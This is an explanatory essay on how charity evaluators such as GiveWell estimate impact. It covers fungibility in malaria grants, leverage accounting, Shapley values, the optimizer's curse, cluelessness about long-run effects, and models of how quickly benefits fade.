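In *The fungibility question* (2024), GiveWell estimated the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay for a program providing preventive malaria medicine to children. The chance was 20% in Sokoto, a Nigerian state, and 65% in Togo. For one of those funders, the Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria internationally, the next-best use of the money was about 14% as valuable as the program. If that figure is used for both funders, a grant keeps 83% of its impact in Sokoto and 44% in Togo. GiveWell's final estimates were about 30 times the value of cash in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo, so other funders explain much of the difference but not all of it.

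These probabilities can change quickly. GiveWell had put the chance that somebody else would pay in Ituri at 15%, but lowered it to 5% after the United States cut its foreign aid and the Global Fund reduced its budget. A donor's money therefore made more difference there, even though the children were no easier to protect.

GiveWell expects that without the $276 million grant, the Global Fund would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets in the country. With the grant, the Global Fund should spend about the same amount, but mostly on delivering nets that AMF has bought. That money stays in malaria prevention and reaches more people, but some of AMF's nets replace ones the Global Fund would have bought. The grant costs $3 per net bought, $6 per additional net and about $4,100 per death prevented.

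The funders describe the baseline differently. GiveWell estimates that about 16 of the country's 26 provinces would have had no campaign between 2027 and 2029. Coefficient Giving (2026), the foundation that supplied $212 million of the grant, gives the number as 10. That may be a mistake, since GiveWell's estimate implies that about 10 provinces would have had a campaign. If 10 were right and the benefits were proportionally smaller, each death prevented would cost about $6,600.

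GiveWell also worries that the Global Fund or other donors might give less, now or in later years, because this grant will pay for roughly two-thirds of the country's net campaigns. No past grant was large enough to show how likely this is. The probabilities for ordinary grants have slightly better support, because GiveWell has looked back at campaigns that AMF considered but did not fund, and other funders paid for some of them.

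When a grant attracts money, the analyst has to decide how to count it. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) imagines a charity that buys $5,000 of pills, which leads a government to spend $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its money. GiveWell has used three methods over the years:

| Method | Calculation | Cost per life |
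|---|---|---|
| Count everyone's costs equally | $10,000 ÷ 1,000 | $10.00 |
| Count government money at half its value | $7,500 ÷ 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Count only the charity's costs, and subtract the lives the government would have saved | $5,000 ÷ 750 | $6.67 |

Only the last method measures the charity's counterfactual impact. It also makes charities that attract other money look better, which creates a temptation to exaggerate. GiveWell (2011) warned that the more leverage a donor claims, the more likely it is that someone else is leveraging the donor's money.

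### When everyone's impact adds up to too much

A net protects nobody until someone buys it and someone delivers it. If neither the buyer nor the deliverer is replaceable, each can truthfully claim the whole benefit as counterfactual impact, like Parfit's four rescuers. The two claims then add up to twice the actual benefit.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, shows that donors who each try to maximize their counterfactual impact can do less good in total. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10. If both choose the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because the project needs both donations. Each therefore prefers it to a separate project with an impact of 10, even though the two separate projects would do 20 units of good in total, 5 more than the joint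 project.

The *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory, divides the total so that the shares always add up to it. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, work out how much each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order. For the joint project, this gives:

| Order of arrival | Alice adds | Bob adds |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, then Bob | 0 | 15 |
| Bob, then Alice | 15 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7.5 | 7.5 |

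A share of 7.5 is less than 10, so donors who maximize their Shapley values choose the separate projects.

Counterfactual impacts can also add up to less than the total impact. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so the counterfactual impact of each was close to zero, while the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. Funging causes a milder shortfall. Suppose AMF spends $1 million on nets, and a government agency that would otherwise have spent $500,000 on nets spends it on something half as valuable. Their combined impact is worth $1.25 million of nets. The counterfactual impacts are $750,000 for AMF and $250,000 for the agency, which is $250,000 less than the total. The Shapley values are $875,000 and $375,000, which add up to the total.

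A donor who chooses between programs by Shapley value can choose badly, though. Suppose $5,000 would save three lives in a program that another donor is 99.9% certain to fund anyway, or one life in a program that nobody else will fund. If both donors pay for the first program, each gets a Shapley value of 1.5 lives, compared with one life for funding the second. But the donor's expected counterfactual impact is 0.003 lives in the first program and one life in the second, so the donor should clearly fund the second. This is a counterexample to Sempere's argument that donors who each maximize Shapley value per dollar will do the most good together.

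Alice's best choice depends on whether Bob's decision is still open. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 toward the joint project and can't get it back, Alice should complete it, because she can add 15 units there and only 10 elsewhere. A careful user of Shapley values would treat Bob's payment as fixed and reach the same answer. If both are still deciding, they should compare the totals, 15 units for the joint project and 20 for separate projects, and agree on a plan. Large funders are often between these two cases. The Global Fund may have settled its budget for one year, but it will see what GiveWell does and can adjust the next year's budget.

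Shapley values are more useful for sharing credit afterward, for example when a prize fund wants to reward everyone who helped. Even then, each contributor's share depends on whom the analyst counts as a separate contributor. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that lead 500,000 more people to get vaccinated at government clinics. Although the reminders have the same effect either way, the charity's cost per vaccination is $0.40 if the government counts as one contributor and $2.20 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary.

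Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, recommend the Shapley value in principle for charities whose benefits come all at once, such as campaigns against a harmful custom that collapses when enough people abandon it. But they think donors can almost never calculate it, because doing so requires knowing what every possible group of contributors could achieve. They accept the ordinary marginal estimate for bed nets, since each extra net does about as much good as the last.

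### Why the winning estimate is probably too high

GiveWell compares many programs and funds those with the highest estimates. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and a program is more likely to be funded if its estimate is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name. It arises even when no individual estimate is biased.

If three options are all worth zero and the estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports an average overestimate of about 2.

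The curse weakens as the options' true values get further apart. If they are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are three apart, the disappointment is 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for the first case, which its correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced to an error in the simulation.

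The remedy is to move each estimate toward a *prior*, meaning what the analyst would have expected before studying that option. The corrected estimate is

α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior, where α = 1 ÷ [1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²]

*The best cause will disappoint you* tests the formula on imaginary charities. Their true effects average zero lives saved per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 100. For well-studied charities the errors have a standard deviation of 50, so α is 0.8, and an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. For speculative charities the errors have a standard deviation of 200, so α is 0.2, and an estimate of 600 lives becomes 120. The speculative charity therefore ranks below the well-studied one after the adjustment.

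In simulations with 15 charities of each kind, picking the highest raw estimate led to a speculative charity 93% of the time. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives. Picking the highest corrected estimate led to a well-studied charity about 90% of the time and saved the most lives. This result depends on the two kinds of charity being equally good on average. If the true effects of speculative charities were also four times as widely spread, both kinds would have an α of 0.8.

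Real analysts see only estimates, so they have to guess both spreads. GiveWell prefers to discount individual inputs. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023) gives the example of treatment for intestinal worms. One trial found that treating children raised their adult income by a surprisingly large amount, and GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect. Its staff find it easier to judge whether an income gain is plausible than whether a final cost-effectiveness figure is.

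Noah Haber, who won a prize from GiveWell for criticizing its methods, recommended ranking programs by a cautious estimate, such as the 20th percentile of the possible results. GiveWell replied that this would penalize uncertainty twice, because the inputs already include discounts. That is a fair objection to a fixed percentile, but discounting inputs one program at a time may still miss the effect of choosing the top programs from a long list. GiveWell acknowledges that it cannot tell whether its discounts make its estimates more accurate, because it rarely observes the true values.

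The nets grant would probably still qualify for funding after a large correction to its estimate. If similar programs average 4 times the benchmark and GiveWell's errors are as widely spread as the true values, then α is 0.5 and the estimate falls from 16 to 10. That is still above the minimum of 6 that GiveWell required at the time. The low end of GiveWell's own middle range for the grant, 5.4 to 20.8, is only slightly below that minimum.

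### What the survivors will do

These estimates all cover a few decades at most. The children the nets save will grow up, work, vote and have children of their own. A larger population may bring more ideas and more workers, or put pressure on land, schools and the climate. Some parents will have fewer children because fewer of theirs die, which offsets part of the increase. Healthier citizens may demand better government, or foreign money may let a bad government neglect its duties. These later effects involve many more people than the original 67,000, and nobody can say with confidence whether they are good on balance.

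The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about later effects. The easier kind to deal with is *simple cluelessness*. Delivering nets on Tuesday instead of Wednesday will slightly change when some couples conceive, and so which children are born. One of those children might become a tyrant, but there is no reason to think this more likely with a Tuesday delivery than with a Wednesday one. The possibilities cancel out in expectation, so the donor can ignore them.

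*Complex cluelessness* arises when there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. There are arguments that a larger population will help and arguments that it will harm, but they rest on different evidence about different mechanisms, so they may not cancel out.

A small example shows how much can depend on how we weigh the later effects. Suppose the lives that the nets save directly are worth 1, and the later effects of a larger population are worth either +10 or −10. If the two are equally likely, the later effects cancel and the nets are worth 1. If the good outcome has a 60% chance, the nets are worth 1 + 2 = 3, and if it has a 40% chance, 1 − 2 = −1. The nets do harm in expectation whenever that chance is below 45%, and few people could defend a choice between 44% and 46%.

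Greaves has considered several responses, including building better models, making bolder guesses and leaving out effects that nobody can estimate. Most charity evaluators leave them out, but this amounts to assuming that the later effects are worth zero. Greaves has more sympathy for choosing projects that aim directly at the distant future, where the intended effect might be large enough to outweigh the unintended ones.

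### Ranges of probability and missing possibilities

Mogensen takes the argument further by suggesting that, when evidence is this ambiguous, a reasonable person may have a range of probabilities for an outcome rather than a single one. Under a rule called *maximality*, an option is then permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the range.

Mogensen compares AMF with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Suppose the wishes are worth roughly zero on the scale above, and the chance that population growth turns out well is anywhere from 40% to 60%. The nets are then worth between −1 and 3, which is better than the wishes under some probabilities and worse under others, so a donor may choose either charity. Mogensen concludes that nobody has a convincing theory of choice that gives proper weight to long-run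 effects and to how little we know about them, and still supports the usual rankings of charities. He doesn't recommend giving to Make-A-Wish.

A range of probabilities still requires a list of things that might happen. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued in a 2025 series of essays that our lists are badly incomplete. We have never thought of some possible consequences and can describe others only in vague terms, such as "a world with better institutions", a problem DiGiovanni calls *unawareness*. A donor in 1900 who tried to list the effects of saving children's lives would have left out nuclear weapons and climate change, and a list made today probably has gaps just as large.

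DiGiovanni rejects the assumption that the missing consequences cancel like those of the delivery truck, because people do not discover considerations at random. They find the ones that their culture, training and interests lead them to look for, so the missing ones may lean in a direction nobody can identify. He concludes that somebody who cares impartially about all consequences often has no reason to prefer one project to another. The argument applies to preventing extinction as well as to bed nets, so aiming at the distant future does not avoid the problem.

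People who still maximize expected value have several replies:

- A donor has to do something, and every choice implies some judgment about the odds. An explicit best guess is at least open to correction.
- If we know nothing about the missing consequences, including which way they lean, zero is the natural estimate of their net value.
- Good forecasters do better than chance on questions that seemed too hard to put numbers on, so rough guesses contain some information.
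- Refusing to settle on a single probability can lose money for certain.

Adam Elga gave an example of passing up a sure gain. One bet costs you $10 if a claim is true and pays $15 if it is false. A second bet pays $15 if the claim is true and costs $10 if it is false. Taking both earns $5 whatever happens. But someone whose probability for the claim ranges from 10% to 80% may turn down each bet as it is offered, since each has an expected loss at one end of the range. A defender of ranges can answer that this person should plan for both bets together, because accepting both is better than refusing both at every probability.

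DiGiovanni replies that having to choose doesn't give anyone a reason to pick one option over another, and that forecasters have proved accurate only on questions that resolve within a few years. The second point is hard to dispute, since nobody has scored a forecast about a health program's effect on the year 3000. But his position also has a drawback, because it gives an impartial donor no reason based on total consequences to prefer saving 67,000 children to burning the money.

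DiGiovanni and colleagues have explored a response called *bracketing*, in which donors set aside the consequences they are clueless about and choose by the rest. The nets clearly help the children who would have died of malaria, so under bracketing the donor should buy them. This fits common sense, but its defenders have to explain why the effects we happen to understand should decide the matter when they may be a small part of the total. The result can also depend on how a donor groups the consequences before setting some aside.

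### How quickly effects wash out

Another way to deal with the distant future is to ask how long the difference made by an action survives. Tarsney's comparison between preventing extinction and funding a health program rests on a model of this. The expected value of the effort against extinction is

p × ∫ v(t) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the change the effort makes to the chance that an intelligent civilization exists a thousand years from now, v(t) is the value of such a civilization per year, and r is the yearly chance of an event that leaves the world the same whether or not anyone made the effort. That event might be a later catastrophe that destroys the civilization the effort had saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another species might have built a civilization in its place.

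To estimate p, Tarsney supposes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point if it devoted all its time and resources to that goal for the next thousand years. A budget of $1 million buys about a trillionth of that effort, so p is about 10⁻¹⁴. The health program provides 10,000 years of healthy life for the same money.

The result depends on what happens to v(t):

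- If 10 billion people live on Earth indefinitely, the integral is 10¹⁰/r, and the effort against extinction is worth 10⁻⁴/r years of life. It beats the health program only if r is below 10⁻⁸ a year, or one in a million per century.
- If people spread through space in all directions, v(t) grows with the cube of time and the integral is proportional to 1/r⁴. Halving r then makes the effort 16 times as valuable. This is the case in which the limit is about 1.3% per century, some 13,000 times as high as for a population that stays on Earth.

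Tarsney regards his value for p as extremely conservative. One reason is diminishing returns, since the first million dollars should achieve far more than the average million in a thousand-year effort. He also thinks early spending does more good because it can prevent disasters that later spending would be too late to stop, but Ord's point about poor foresight weakens that reason. If p were a thousand times higher, the limits on r would rise to about 0.1% per century on Earth and 7% per century in space.

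Uncertainty about r favors the effort against extinction, as it did in Thorstad's model. Suppose there is only a 1-in-1,000 chance that people will settle space with r at a tenth of the limit. If they do, the effort is worth 10,000 times as much as the health program, so this chance alone makes its expected value 10 times the program's. Tarsney therefore concludes that the effort is the better choice for anyone who simply maximizes expected value, but that under some reasonable views about the future its advantage depends entirely on tiny chances of enormous payoffs.

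The model leaves out the health program's own later effects, which could also fade slowly. If the nets change the size of the population and that change fades by 1% a year, its total effect is about 100 times the effect in the first year. At 0.1% a year, it is about 1,000 times. Slower fading makes the donor's problem worse because the total effect grows while its sign remains just as unclear.

### Does any benefit last more than a few centuries?

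Vasco Grilo, a regular contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks the answer is probably no. In a discussion of Ord's curves, he pointed out that when researchers can measure a program's effects accurately, as in global health, those effects seem to fade to nothing within decades or centuries. He knows of no credible estimate that shows otherwise, and he treats this as strong evidence that other benefits fade too.

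Ord replied that most programs do not try to have permanent effects, and that some changes clearly have lasted. No home had electrical appliances before the nineteenth century, and homes may now have them for as long as humanity exists. He accepted that somebody else would probably have made the discoveries of James Clerk Maxwell, the physicist who unified electricity and magnetism, but said they would have come later and delayed the discoveries that built on them. Ord doubts that the difference would disappear until people had discovered practically everything, although it might shrink. Grilo asked why it would not be close to zero after a few centuries. Neither has data that could settle this, and Ord said he would welcome attempts to measure such effects.

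Another participant in these debates suggested that conservationists who save a species might make a permanent difference, because evolution may need millions of years to replace the diversity lost when one goes extinct. Grilo answered that he counts only wellbeing and does not see how saving a species would raise it forever. He also wanted evidence from actual cases.

That demand is hard to meet even if some effects do last. Studies of health programs follow people for a few decades at most, so they could not have detected a benefit that lasts a thousand years. The lack of measured examples is therefore weak evidence that none exist. But without such examples, anyone who claims a lasting effect needs to explain what would keep it going.

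Preventing extinction comes with such an explanation, because extinction is permanent. In a separate exchange, a commenter told Grilo that if the future is enormously valuable, a real increase in the chance of surviving next year must be too, unless the chances of surviving later years happen to fall by just enough to cancel it. Grilo still guesses that the future is astronomically valuable but that no action is astronomically cost-effective. To hold both views, he has to believe either that nobody can change the chance of survival by more than a tiny amount or that a fall in later chances would cancel the gain.

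The nets have no mechanism as clear as this. Whether the 67,000 survivors add people to every later generation depends on what limits family size, as in Alexandrie and Eden's model. If the limit is land or other resources, the difference will fade much as Grilo expects.
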